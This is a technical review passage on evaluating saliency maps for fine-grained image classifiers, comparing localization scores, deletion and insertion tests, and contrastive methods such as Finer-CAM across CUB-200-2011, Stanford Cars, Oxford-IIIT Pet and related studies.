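Empty maps turn up in real results. *Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Image Classification* (Shu, 2025) measured localization for a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on three fine-grained datasets. The table gives the results for the plain input gradient. On every dataset the mean IoU is almost exactly half the pixel accuracy, as it would be if thresholding left almost nothing of the map. In that case, we can also use the pixel accuracy to estimate roughly how much of the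 picture the marked region fills, which Shu does not report.

| Dataset | Pixel accuracy | Mean IoU | Implied size of the marked region |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 | 77.4% | 38.9% | 23% of the picture |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 59.1% | 29.7% | 41% |
| Stanford Dogs (120 breeds) | 27.7% | 13.9% | 72% |

The input gradient scores higher on CUB-200-2011 (77%) than on Stanford Dogs (28%) because most of each bird picture is background, while most of each dog picture is dog. It is no better on birds than on dogs here. The implied sizes are only estimates. Shu describes the regions as bounding boxes, but the boxes supplied with Oxford-IIIT Pet surround only the head, and 41% seems large for a head, so the figure may refer to the whole animal.

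The blind scores for Stanford Cars are easy to calculate from the dataset's bounding boxes, and are probably high because a single car usually takes up much of the frame. The same is true of ImageNet, so the large share of DAVE's score that Wróbel and colleagues found inside the boxes is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the picture the boxes cover. Their grids of four photographs don't have this problem.

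### How much a hit should persuade

Suppose that 80 of 100 bird classifiers use the bird itself and the other 20 rely on a shortcut, such as the water behind it. A saliency method produces maps that fall on the bird for 76 of the first group (95%) and 17 of the second (85%). Of the 93 classifiers with a sensible-looking map, 76 use the bird, or about 82%. Without the map, we would have put the chance at 80%, so seeing it raises our confidence by about two percentage points.

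If the maps fell on the bird for only 20% of the shortcut classifiers, there would be 4 of those among the sensible-looking maps instead of 17. Confidence would then rise to 76 out of 80, or 95%. The method is equally good at showing the bird when the bird matters in both cases, so the whole difference comes from what it does when the bird doesn't matter. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{bird}\mid\text{hit})}{P(\text{shortcut}\mid\text{hit})}=\frac{0.80}{0.20}\times\frac{P(\text{hit}\mid\text{bird})}{P(\text{hit}\mid\text{shortcut})}$$

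and the last fraction is 1.12 in the first case and 4.75 in the second.

These numbers are invented, but there are good reasons to fear that the real ones are closer to the first case. Many maps fall on a large, central object by chance. Guided backpropagation highlights the bird for any network, and if Srinivas and Fleuret are right, even a plain gradient can be bird-shaped when the network identifies the species by other means.

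If a saliency method tends to highlight large central objects, it does so in every picture, so a tenth sensible map from the same classifier adds almost no evidence to the first. Someone who treated the ten maps as independent would multiply the odds by 1.12 ten times and end up 92% confident, which is too high.

A map that misses the bird is more informative than one that falls on it. In the first case, 4 classifiers that use the bird and 3 that use the shortcut have maps that miss the bird, so confidence that a classifier with such a map uses the bird falls from 80% to 57%. In the second case, it falls to 20%.

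### Better overlap without better faithfulness

If good localization were a sign of faithfulness, a change that improved one should generally improve the other. Shu's results provide a test, because they compare networks trained in the ordinary way with networks trained by a procedure called Spatial Information Bottleneck, or S-IB. The saliency methods stay the same. During training, S-IB computes

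$$R(x)=\nabla_x\,\tfrac12\lVert p(x)\rVert^2$$

where $p(x)$ is the list of class probabilities. $R$ shows how a small change to each pixel would make the probabilities more or less concentrated on a few classes. S-IB treats the areas where $R$ is largest as foreground, without any information about where the object is. It then adds two terms to the usual training loss $\mathcal L_{\text{ce}}$:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{ce}}+1000\,e^{V}+0.01\,e^{-D}$$

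Training lowers $V$, the variance of $R$ outside the foreground, and raises $D$, which measures whether images with similar foregrounds also have similar values of $R$ there.

Localization on ResNet-50, averaged over the three fine-grained datasets, improved for all six saliency methods Shu tested. The Oxford-IIIT Pet results show how the deletion and insertion scores changed. These scores track the class probability as pixels are removed or added in the order the map ranks them. Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM are variants of Grad-CAM.

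| Method | Mean IoU (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 29.66 → 29.67 | 36.1 → 39.5 | 16.5 → 19.5 |
| Guided backpropagation | 29.60 → 29.65 | 52.7 → 54.4 | 10.6 → 10.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 29.62 → 29.70 | 44.9 → 47.8 | 13.3 → 17.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 52.09 → 53.67 | 69.0 → 75.9 | 20.2 → 22.5 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 53.34 → 54.96 | 68.4 → 75.6 | 19.9 → 22.2 |
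| Score-CAM | 54.72 → 56.01 | 68.1 → 75.4 | 19.7 → 21.6 |

Overlap rose and insertion improved for every method, but deletion got worse for every method and also when Shu used $R$ itself as a map. The gains in overlap are small, at most 0.08 points for the top three rows, whose overlap scores are still about what an empty map would get.

The scores changed in different combinations on other datasets. On CUB-200-2011, Grad-CAM's mean IoU rose only from 53.8 to 54.2, while its insertion score rose from 56.9 to 70.1. On Stanford Dogs, deletion scores improved for all seven kinds of map. Across four networks and three datasets, average insertion improved in all 12 combinations and average deletion worsened in 9. On ImageNet, both improved on average, but Shu did not measure localization there. Either score would be hard to predict from the change in IoU.

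Insertion scores may have risen for reasons unrelated to the maps. Adebayo and colleagues showed that guided backpropagation maps hardly depend on the network, yet the insertion score of these maps on CUB-200-2011 rose from 42.1 to 50.0. This is probably because S-IB networks cope better with partly hidden pictures, whatever order the pixels appear in. Shu's control with a random foreground also suggests this, since it achieved 3.2 of the 10.7 points that S-IB gained on average for this network and dataset. Shu did not measure the variation between repeated training runs in every setting, and claims no statistical significance for the differences.

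*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* supports its title's claim with an experiment on brain scans. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) used 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. Each slice showed one of three types of tumour, which radiologists had outlined. They trained one ResNet-50 in the ordinary way and another with an added term that rewards consistency, meaning that flipping or cropping a scan should flip or shift its Grad-CAM map accordingly. Neither network saw the outlines during training.

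| | Ordinary training | With the consistency term |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Pointing game | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Localization improved clearly, while of three measures of faithfulness one got better, one got worse and one stayed the same. The differences in insertion and deletion are no larger than the variation between the five patient splits (standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.07), and Akter and colleagues used one random seed, so these results are not enough to conclude that the consistency term made the maps less faithful. They conclude only that the gain in localization did not bring a consistent gain in faithfulness.

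Earlier work had shown that the tumour type in Akter and colleagues' dataset can be predicted from parts of the scan outside the tumour, because different types tend to appear in slices from different parts of the head. For pituitary tumours, the ordinary network was 95% accurate, but its maps peaked inside the tumour in only 7% of cases. If the network recognizes these slices by the surrounding anatomy, a faithful map should miss the tumour, and a training method that moves the map onto the tumour makes it more plausible but less faithful. Akter and colleagues did not test whether the network relies on the surrounding anatomy.

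### Does less red on the background mean less reliance on it?

Researchers sometimes treat the share of the score on the background as a measure of how much a network relies on the background. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (Kibria and Lafond, 2026) does so in a carefully matched experiment on whether learning to describe birds in words changes how a network later recognizes them.

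The experiment started with two copies of a vision transformer already trained on ImageNet. One was trained to classify the birds in CUB-200-2011, and the other to caption them by passing its output to GPT-2, an older language model whose weights stayed fixed. People had written the captions used for training, describing each bird without mentioning its species or the background. Both copies then got the same further training in classification and reached similar accuracy, 85.7% for the classification-tuned network and 84.7% for the caption-tuned one.

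Kibria and Lafond made maps with attention rollout and with a variant that weights each attention head by its gradient. They then measured the background fraction, which is one minus the share on the bird's outline:

$$F_{bg}=\frac{\sum_{p\in B}S(p)}{\sum_pS(p)}$$

where $B$ is the set of background pixels. To see whether the ranking of the patches mattered to the network, they also replaced patches with a median colour, either from the most to the least salient or in the opposite order, and recorded the area under the curve of the class probability. The results are averages over three training runs.

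| Measure | Map | Classification-tuned | Caption-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background fraction, birds | Gradient-weighted | 0.685 | 0.614 |
| Background fraction, birds | Rollout | 0.612 | 0.564 |
| Background fraction, pets | Gradient-weighted | 0.528 | 0.479 |
| Background fraction, pets | Rollout | 0.422 | 0.376 |
| Most salient patches masked first, birds | Gradient-weighted | 0.176 | 0.133 |
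| Least salient patches masked first, birds | Gradient-weighted | 0.772 | 0.705 |

The caption-tuned network has a lower background fraction in every comparison. It also puts somewhat more of its score near the 15 marked body parts, relative to the rest of the bird. The captions for Oxford-IIIT Pet were generated by a model and described the scene as well as the animal, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on captions that omit the background. Kibria and Lafond conclude that caption-tuned networks are "less reliant on background regions".

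The maps don't give enough support for that step. For the same classification-tuned network, the background fraction is 0.685 with one saliency method and 0.612 with the other. Changing the method therefore shifts the fraction about as much as caption training does, even though the network's reliance on the background stays the same. In a repeat with a larger transformer, rollout put more saliency on the background than the gradient-weighted variant did, and caption training lowered rollout's fraction only from 0.687 to 0.680. The absolute values are also hard to take literally, since 0.685 would mean that a network that recognizes birds with 86% accuracy bases over two thirds of its decisions on branches and sky. The bird probably fills less than a quarter of the picture, though, so an even map would put more than three quarters of its saliency on the background, and 0.685 looks better by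 comparison.

The masking results add evidence because they measure the network's output. When Kibria and Lafond mask the most salient patches first, the caption-tuned network loses confidence faster, even after they divide each curve by the network's original confidence. So its top-ranked patches do seem to affect its confidence more.

But the caption-tuned network also has a lower score when the least salient patches are masked first. If it relied less on the background, and its maps correctly ranked the background low, one would expect its score to be higher than the other network's. Perhaps it is more sensitive to masking in general, or less confident to begin with. The low-ranked patches also include some of the bird, so the result doesn't refute the claim about the background. Kibria and Lafond advise caution, since saliency methods are not causal. They never changed the background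 while leaving the bird alone, which would have tested the claim directly.

### Rewarding maps for landing on the object

Training can also target the overlap itself. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL this way, though that model answers questions about pictures in words and so is not a classifier in the usual sense. It used 8,080 questions, each with a box around the part of the picture that matters for the answer. The model generated eight answers to each question. Each answer received rewards for being correct and for having the right format, plus a third reward equal to the share of its saliency map inside the box. Training then made the answers with higher rewards more likely.

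On new questions, the average share rose from 19.3% to 30.1% and the pointing game score from 24.5% to 38.6%. More than half of each gain also appeared in a comparison model trained without the saliency reward, which reached 25.3% and 32.6%. The saliency reward also improved the answers, which suggests that it changed more than the maps. The full method scored 1.5% higher than the comparison model on average across nine benchmarks, and a version trained with the saliency reward alone came within 0.6% of the full method.

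The maps may no longer be accurate after such training. A model can raise its reward by relying more on what is in the box, or by using the rest of the image in ways the saliency method doesn't detect. Gong and colleagues chose a fast method that adds up the direct contributions of image patches to each word of the answer. It leaves out contributions that pass through other parts of the network first, so information from outside the box could still affect the answer without appearing on the map. They concede that slower methods may be more faithful. The method did as well as or better than most alternatives in their deletion and insertion tests, but those tests used the original model, before it was rewarded for producing a particular kind of map.

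Gong and colleagues nevertheless evaluate the faithfulness of the model's reasoning by how much its maps overlap with the boxes. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned against judging faithfulness by comparison with human labels, and this model was also trained to maximize that overlap.

### Where people look

Boxes and outlines mark where the object is, but people use only part of an object to recognize it. Eye-tracking gives a standard closer to what people use. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used eye-tracking recordings of people looking at 144 ImageNet pictures of things such as lions, harps and pizzas. In one task, the viewers named the object as fast as they could. In another, they explained why the picture deserved its label, as if to a young child.

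Liu and colleagues then used these records of human attention as saliency maps for two ImageNet classifiers. In deletion and insertion tests, the human maps were less faithful than Grad-CAM's. The maps from the explanation task did better than those from the naming task, perhaps because people look at more of the object when they have to explain.

Next they built an adjustable version of Grad-CAM, with eight parameters for weighting and smoothing, and fitted it to the human maps. The fitted maps resembled human attention more closely, with correlations above 0.7 for the explanation task, but on most measures they were slightly less faithful to these classifiers than ordinary Grad-CAM maps.

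The outcome was different for object detectors, which have to locate every car, bus and truck in a street scene and so have less room to rely on the surroundings. The human maps were mostly more faithful than the existing saliency methods, and fitting to human attention improved both plausibility and faithfulness. Even so, similarity to human attention was a poor guide to faithfulness for individual pictures. Its correlation with the insertion score was 0.09 for one detector and 0.18 for the other, and it had no significant correlation with the deletion score for either.

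The networks in that study are now old. *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023), published the same year, reached a similar conclusion about a different intervention, using small photographs and medical images. It compared ordinary networks with networks built to withstand noise, which tend to have more plausible maps. Its own measure of faithfulness adds the map to the image and records how far accuracy drops. By that measure, the robust networks' maps were not generally more faithful.

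### When the overlap is worth measuring

Localization is still useful for finding problems. It doesn't require altering the pictures, so the results don't depend on how a network responds to grey squares. A map that misses the object is also more informative than one that falls on it. When a network is 95% accurate but its maps peak inside the tumour in only 7% of cases, there is good reason to look for a cue elsewhere in the scan. This doesn't prove that such a cue exists, because the maps may be wrong.

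A map that falls on the object is stronger evidence when a blind guess would rarely fall there. Small or off-centre objects therefore make better tests, as do images with several classes of object, where the map for each class, such as "dog" or "cat", has to fall on the matching object. If papers reported the scores of a uniform map and a central square alongside the method's own, readers could see how much of the overlap comes from the way people frame photographs.

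None of this helps when the cue lies on the object. If a network recognizes a breed by a collar that its owners often choose, a faithful map highlights the collar, and the pointing game counts this as a hit because the collar is on the dog.

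## What changes when every class is the same kind of object?

All 200 classes in CUB-200-2011 are birds, so a network that had learned only to find birds would have to guess the species and would be right about once in 200 attempts. A map with a red patch on the bird fits any of the 200 answers. It may explain why the logits for birds are high, but not why "indigo bunting" scored higher than "blue grosbeak". Kibria and Lafond found that their caption-tuned network's maps were more bird-centred for incorrect predictions as well as correct ones.

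Some ImageNet classes are easier to tell apart than others. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2021) reports that 116 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds. Evidence that a photograph of an Afghan hound shows a dog lets a network rule out the other 884 classes, but the network must still choose among the 116 breeds.

Kim and colleagues showed this difference with CALM, a classifier that divides its evidence for each class among locations in the picture, so one can add up the maps for several classes. The map for "Afghan hound" covered only part of the dog. The sum of the maps for all the dog breeds covered the whole dog, and the sum for all 1,000 classes extended into the background. On CUB-200-2011, adding up the maps for all 200 species raised the localization score of one version of CALM from 52.5 to 65.4, even though the summed map no longer depends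 on the species.

### Similar maps for different labels

One can check whether a map is specific to the species by comparing maps of two labels for the same photograph, as Trędowicz and colleagues did with video clips. *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) does this for five CUB pictures and their five labels, using a method related to Integrated Gradients. The maps for the correct species were clearly the strongest, but those for the wrong species were not empty.

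Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, ran a larger test on ImageNet. For each picture, they made one map for the network's top class and one for its second choice, then measured the overlap between the highest-scoring 5% of pixels in each map. Two random selections would share about 5% of their pixels. They set a lenient standard, requiring only a median overlap below half. Grad-CAM failed on three of four convolutional networks (ResNet-50, VGG-19 and ConvNeXt). It passed on the fourth, DenseNet-201, but failed there too when they took the maps from a different layer.

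Results from an older measure suggested a similar problem with birds. *COSE* (Daroya, Sun and Maji, 2023) scored saliency methods on two properties. Consistency $c$ is high if the map stays the same when a change to the picture, such as a flip, doesn't change the prediction. Sensitivity $s$ is high if the map changes when the prediction changes, either because the picture is different or because the network is at an earlier stage of training. The COSE score is their harmonic mean, $2cs/(c+s)$.

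Grad-CAM had the best COSE score in 65% of the settings, but on CUB with a ResNet-50 it scored only 44.0%, against 60.1% for Integrated Gradients. Daroya and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM's maps vary too little on fine-grained datasets, probably because they mark large areas in which small differences disappear. The gap on CUB depends heavily on the ResNet-50. On the other three networks in their table, Grad-CAM averages 62.6% on CUB and Integrated Gradients 61.9%. COSE never compares maps for two species on the same photograph, so it is only indirect evidence that Grad-CAM fails to distinguish species.

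### Explaining the difference between two logits

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Finer-CAM* that Grad-CAM has trouble with similar classes because it explains a single logit. Anything that raises the logit for one species of blue bird tends to raise the logits for other blue birds too. Finer-CAM keeps the Grad-CAM procedure but explains the difference between two logits.

It starts by passing the photograph through the network, which yields the feature maps $A^k$ and a logit $y$ for every class. The user picks a target class $c$ and a similar class $d$. Finer-CAM then computes the gradient of $y^c-\gamma y^d$ instead of the gradient of $y^c$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. Because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, each feature map gets the weight

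$$\alpha_k^{c,d}=\alpha_k^c-\gamma\,\alpha_k^d$$

As in Grad-CAM, the last step adds up the weighted feature maps and drops negative totals. The method doesn't need a photograph of the similar class, because the network's weights for that class are enough.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of blue grosbeaks and grandalas, two blue birds that differ mainly in wing colour. Suppose a network has one feature map for a blue body and another for the grosbeak's wing colour, and each responds with strength 1 to a photograph of a grosbeak. The body map has a weight of 5 for both species. The wing map has a weight of 1 for the grosbeak and 0 for the grandala, so the logits are 6 for the grosbeak and 5 for the grandala.

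| Map | Score on the body | Score on the wing |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM for "blue grosbeak" | 5 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM for "grandala" | 5 | 0 |
| Finer-CAM for "blue grosbeak" against "grandala", $\gamma=1$ | 0 | 1 |
| The same with $\gamma=0.6$ | 2 | 1 |

Both ordinary maps are red on the body. With $\gamma=1$ the body disappears and only the wing remains.

Adding a third class shows that the ordinary map is not wrong. If "crow" has a weight of 0 for both features, its logit is 0, and the network gives the grosbeak 73%, the grandala 27% and the crow 0.2%. If we cover the wing, the grosbeak and the grandala tie at just under 50% each. If we cover the body instead, the crow rises to 21% and the grosbeak falls to 58%, but the grosbeak is still 2.7 times as likely as the grandala. The network therefore uses the body to rule out the crow and the wing to tell the grosbeak from the grandala.

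Zhang and colleagues use $\gamma=0.6$ by default and average the weights over the three most similar classes. In the toy example, the body would still be twice as red as the wing at that setting, and $\gamma$ would have to exceed 0.8 for the wing to be redder. The weaker comparison also cancels less of any function added to every logit. A full logit difference removes such a function entirely, as Srinivas and Fleuret's argument requires, but with $\gamma=0.6$ about 40% of it remains.

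Subtracting two finished Grad-CAM maps does not give the same result. Suppose the weighted total at some location is −3 for the grosbeak and −5 for the grandala. Grad-CAM sets both to zero, so subtracting the maps gives zero, even though the grosbeak's total is higher by 2. Zhang and colleagues found that maps made by subtraction were noisier.

A contrastive map explains why a network chose one class over a named alternative, so the highlighted region can change with the alternative. On a bird with a yellow neck and chest, Grad-CAM highlighted the yellow plumage, while comparisons with three similar species highlighted the wing, the head and the back. Contrastive maps can also help explain mistakes. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) discusses a cactus wren that a network mistook for a roadrunner. According to the maps, features of the head favoured the roadrunner, and the foot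 was the main evidence for the wren.

### Does Finer-CAM explain the decision better?

Zhang and colleagues tested Finer-CAM on classifiers built from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. They left CLIP's image network unchanged and trained only a final layer on each dataset. To judge the maps, they blacked out or otherwise masked the highest-scoring 5% of pixels and recorded the relative drop:

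$$\mathrm{RD}=(p^c-p^c_\star)-(p^d-p^d_\star)$$

Here $p^c$ and $p^d$ are the probabilities of the target and the most similar class, and the star marks the values after masking. In the toy example, covering the wing gives a relative drop of 0.46 and covering the body only 0.10, so the measure is correctly higher for the wing, the part that separates the two species.

The table shows how the results changed when Finer-CAM replaced Grad-CAM. Birds-525 is another set of bird photographs, and FishVista is a set of fish images.

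| Dataset | Classifier's accuracy | Deletion score (lower is better) | Relative drop (higher is better) | Share inside the object's box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 | 58.4% | 0.024 → 0.024 | 0.101 → 0.112 | 0.582 → 0.629 |
| Stanford Cars | 64.9% | 0.024 → 0.024 | 0.055 → 0.060 | 0.561 → 0.565 |
| Birds-525 | 95.3% | 0.079 → 0.076 | 0.174 → 0.192 | – |
| Aircraft | 53.9% | 0.039 → 0.039 | 0.097 → 0.113 | 0.608 → 0.614 |
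| FishVista | 64.6% | 0.037 → 0.039 | 0.177 → 0.193 | – |

The relative drop, a test of faithfulness, improved on every dataset, though by only about one percentage point on CUB and half a point on Cars. The supplement to *Finer-CAM* repeats the tests with DINOv2, an image network trained without labels, and three kinds of map. The relative drop improved in 14 of 15 combinations, while the deletion score got worse in 11. Zhang and colleagues object that the deletion score measures only the target class and not competing classes, which is fair when the map is meant to explain a comparison.

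The relative drop favours Finer-CAM because both involve the same kind of difference. On Birds-525, comparing the target with the network's second choice gave the best result, 0.198, and Zhang and colleagues say that this comparison optimizes the measure directly. Comparing the target with the fourth choice gave 0.174, no better than Grad-CAM. The gain is therefore evidence about one comparison, and a map can be good for that comparison without being a better explanation in general.

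The share of saliency inside the box measures localization. It counts the body as much as the wing, so it can't show whether Finer-CAM found the right part of the bird. A good contrastive map may even score worse. In one CUB photograph, Grad-CAM marked the beach behind the bird and Finer-CAM did not, which makes sense if the similar species also tends to appear on beaches. If that species usually appeared in forests, the classifier might have used the beach to tell the two apart, and a faithful contrastive map would have to mark it.

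Zhang and colleagues also compared some maps with the traits that distinguish two species. They took the three CUB attributes that differed most and used CLIP to make maps for phrases such as "red epaulets", the red patches on a bird's shoulders. In the two examples they discuss, the classifier's contrastive map highlighted one of these traits. This is a useful illustration, but it compares one map with another and doesn't test what happens when the trait is missing. They also report that Finer-CAM often fails when the classifier is wrong, which is a serious limitation for a classifier with 58.4% accuracy.

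CASE, the contrastive method of Williamson and colleagues, also has mixed results. It takes the gradient for the target class and removes the part that points in the same direction as the average gradient for the three classes the network most often confuses with it. For the grosbeak and the grandala, this would remove the body entirely. CASE maps for the top two classes overlapped by less than half on all four networks, but this is partly because the method is designed to delete what similar classes share. On ResNet-50, masking the top 5% of pixels lowered confidence by 14.1 percentage points with CASE and 13.6 with Grad-CAM, a difference that is not significant.

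### What exactly is the map supposed to explain?

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) classifies maps by the question the user wants answered. A pointwise question is "Why a husky?", and a contrastive one is "Why a husky and not a shih-tzu?" Either kind can concern a single class or a whole group, as in "Why a dog?" In these terms, a map with a red patch over a CUB bird at best answers a pointwise question about the group, while a birdwatcher probably wants to know why the bird is this species and not a similar one.

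Each of the four proposed measures of faithfulness blacks out the highest-scoring pixels in steps of 10% and averages the effect on the class probabilities. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and higher scores are better. Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA) extends Integrated Gradients to several layers of the network.

| Measure | Example question | Effect measured | IIA | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients |
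|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | Why a sports car and not a convertible? | Gap between the two probabilities | 25.1 | 22.6 | 13.5 |
| CGC | Why a sports car and not another car? | Fall for the sports car and average rise for other cars | 5.4 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| PGS | Why a car? | Average fall for all kinds of car | 46.2 | 42.6 | 27.6 |
| CGS | Why a car and not a truck? | Average fall for cars and average rise for trucks | 36.4 | 32.5 | 23.5 |

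IIA came first on all four measures for every network and dataset. Three of the four researchers who proposed the taxonomy also helped develop IIA. For each measure, the four researchers adapted the maps to the question, for instance by explaining a logit difference. The table therefore doesn't show how much worse an ordinary map would work for a contrastive question, a comparison needed to judge how much the distinction matters.

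Elisha and colleagues conclude from the higher PGS and CGS scores that groups are easier to explain than single classes. That may be true, but the scores are not comparable. The formula for PGS is

$$\mathrm{PGS}=\mathrm{AUC}_\alpha\Big[\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{k\in G}\big(f_k(x)-f_k(x_\alpha)\big)\Big]$$

where $G$ is the group, $f_k$ the probability of class $k$, and $x_\alpha$ the picture with a fraction $\alpha$ of its pixels blacked out. Every group has at least five classes, and their probabilities add up to at most 1, so the average fall can't exceed 0.2. A score of 46.2 can't be a percentage of that quantity. The published figures must use a different scale or a sum instead of an average.

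CCS has a different problem. It removes the evidence that a map marks for the runner-up $B$ over the top class $A$, then records the gap $f_A-f_B$ without subtracting the initial gap. If $A$ starts at 80% and $B$ at 10%, removing only irrelevant pixels leaves the gap at 70 points, so a map that marks only those pixels gets a good score. The relative drop avoids this by measuring the change in the gap.

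### What bird parts can verify

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* uses ImageNet and two other collections of everyday photographs, and doesn't try any of those four measures on CUB, Cars or Pet. CUB allows a different kind of check, because its annotators recorded 312 attributes, such as a black crown, as well as the body-part points.

Kim and colleagues used these annotations to decide which parts of a photograph a map should highlight to explain why a bird belongs to species A and not B. They listed the attributes that only one of the two species has, found the body parts those attributes belong to, and marked these parts in each photograph. For the fish crow and Brandt's cormorant, the parts are the head and the wing. They subtracted each method's map for B from its map for A and measured how well the result identified the marked pixels. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the input gradient scored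 13.9, Integrated Gradients 15.7, CAM (the forerunner of Grad-CAM) 29.6 and the best version of CALM 34.3. Subtracting finished maps may have put CAM at a disadvantage, for the reason Zhang and colleagues give.

This standard suits only a few pairs of species. Kim and colleagues kept the pairs that differ in one, two or three of seven parts, which left 191 of the 19,900 possible pairs. *SCOUT* (2020), an earlier method for contrastive explanations, ranked combinations of a part and two species by how much the part's attributes differ between the species. It accepted the top 80% as correct answers, so almost any map would match one.

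The attributes can also leave out the feature that distinguishes two species. According to *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025), the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak have identical lists of most likely attributes in CUB, but birdwatchers can tell them apart by the grosbeak's bigger, heavier beak, so the researchers had to mark the beaks themselves. If maps were scored by the attribute lists alone, one that correctly marked the beak would get no credit.

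The part positions are approximate too. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) describes them as clicks by several online workers on the centre of each part, with a note of whether the part is visible. That project used a 10-by-10-pixel square around each click, while Kim and colleagues assigned each pixel to the nearest part. A highlight on the edge of a wing could therefore count as being on the wing under one rule but not the other.

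The main problem is that a network need not use the parts that experts use, and better annotations would not solve this. The network might tell the fish crow from the cormorant by the water behind the cormorant. A faithful map would then highlight the water and fail the test, while a map that wrongly highlighted the head and wing would pass.

Even when a saliency map highlights a bird's wing, the evidence may not have come from the wing, because in the later layers of an ordinary network, the features at that location may also carry information from the beak. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) tries to prevent this leakage with a transformer that separates the parts at the input and processes each one on its own.

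This limited check isn't possible on Stanford Cars or Oxford-IIIT Pet, because neither dataset lists attributes that could be used to work out how two classes differ. Zhang and colleagues could compare their maps only with the bounding boxes around the cars, and they did not test Oxford-IIIT Pet. There, a Siamese would be easier to tell from a beagle than from a Birman, another cat breed, because much of the evidence against the beagle would concern the difference between cats and dogs. To create a standard for cars like the one for birds, someone would have to mark the grilles, headlights and badges in the photographs and record which of them differ between each pair of models.

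## Does hiding or revealing the highlighted pixels settle the question?

Deletion and insertion tests compare a saliency map with the network's own output, so they work on any dataset, even one where nobody has marked the beaks or headlights. Many papers offer them as their main evidence that a method is faithful.

The deletion score of Petsiuk and colleagues takes five steps:

1. Note the class that the network predicts for the picture.
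2. Rank the pixels from the highest saliency to the lowest.
3. Replace the top-ranked pixels with a fill, such as black, and record the probability of that class.
4. Replace the next group as well, and continue until only fill remains.
5. Average the recorded probabilities. A low average counts as good.

The insertion score uses the same ranking but builds the picture up:

1. Start with nothing but fill, often a heavily blurred copy of the picture.
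2. Restore the top-ranked pixels and record the probability.
3. Continue until the picture is complete.
4. Average the recorded probabilities. A high average counts as good.

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write the two scores as

$$\text{deletion}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}f_t\big(I\odot(1-M^{(k)})+I_0\odot M^{(k)}\big)$$

$$\text{insertion}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}f_t\big(I\odot M^{(k)}+I_0\odot(1-M^{(k)})\big)$$

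where $I$ is the picture, $I_0$ the fill, $f_t$ the probability of the class, and $M^{(k)}$ a mask that is 1 on the $k$ highest-ranked of the $N$ pixels and 0 elsewhere.

Suppose a picture has four regions, and the network gives "indigo bunting" a probability of 0.90. Map A ranks the head first, then the wing, the branch and the sky. Map B ranks them in the opposite order.

| Regions changed so far | A, deletion | A, insertion | B, deletion | B, insertion |
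|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.39 |

A does better on both scores. The scores depend only on how a map ranks the regions, so a map that gave the head 100 and the wing 3 would score the same as one that gave them 4 and 3.

### Needed or enough

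Suppose the score for a bird is 0.9 if the head is visible, 0.8 if only the wing is visible, and 0 if neither is visible.

| Part | Loss when only this part is hidden | Score when only this part is visible |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Wing | 0 | 0.8 |
| Branch | 0 | 0 |

A map of what the network needs would be faintly red on the head and blank everywhere else, while a map of what is enough for the network would be strongly red on both the head and the wing. Both maps are correct, because the first shows the effect of hiding parts of the image and the second shows the effect of revealing them.

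This redundancy affects the two scores differently. If a map ranks the head first, the wing second and the branch last, the deletion curve runs 0.8, 0, 0 and averages 0.27. Ranking the branch ahead of the wing changes the curve to 0.8, 0.8, 0, which averages 0.53. The insertion score is 0.9 either way, because the head alone gives the full score. Insertion therefore rewards a map for ranking one sufficient part first, while deletion also rewards it for ranking the backup next. Even the best ranking has a deletion score of 0.27 here, but it would score 0 if the network used only the head.

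*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) shows that real photographs can have this kind of redundancy. Its tool, ReX, looks for small sets of pixels that preserve the label when the rest of the image is masked. In a photograph of a starfish, ReX found four separate regions that were each sufficient. The starfish map had a very good normalized insertion score of 0.97, but a deletion score of 0.32. The map for a photograph of a bison with only one such region had a better deletion score, 0.10.

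Chockler and colleagues conclude that deletion is not a robust measure of an explanation's quality. The starfish example is a good reason not to compare deletion scores between pictures, but a weaker reason to ignore them when comparing two maps of the same picture, since a map that misses the wing deserves a worse score than one that finds it. They also have a stake in the conclusion, because their own method, ReX, does worse on deletion than on insertion. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, it had the best insertion score of nine methods but scored 0.34 on deletion, against 0.10 for GradientSHAP, a relative of Integrated Gradients.

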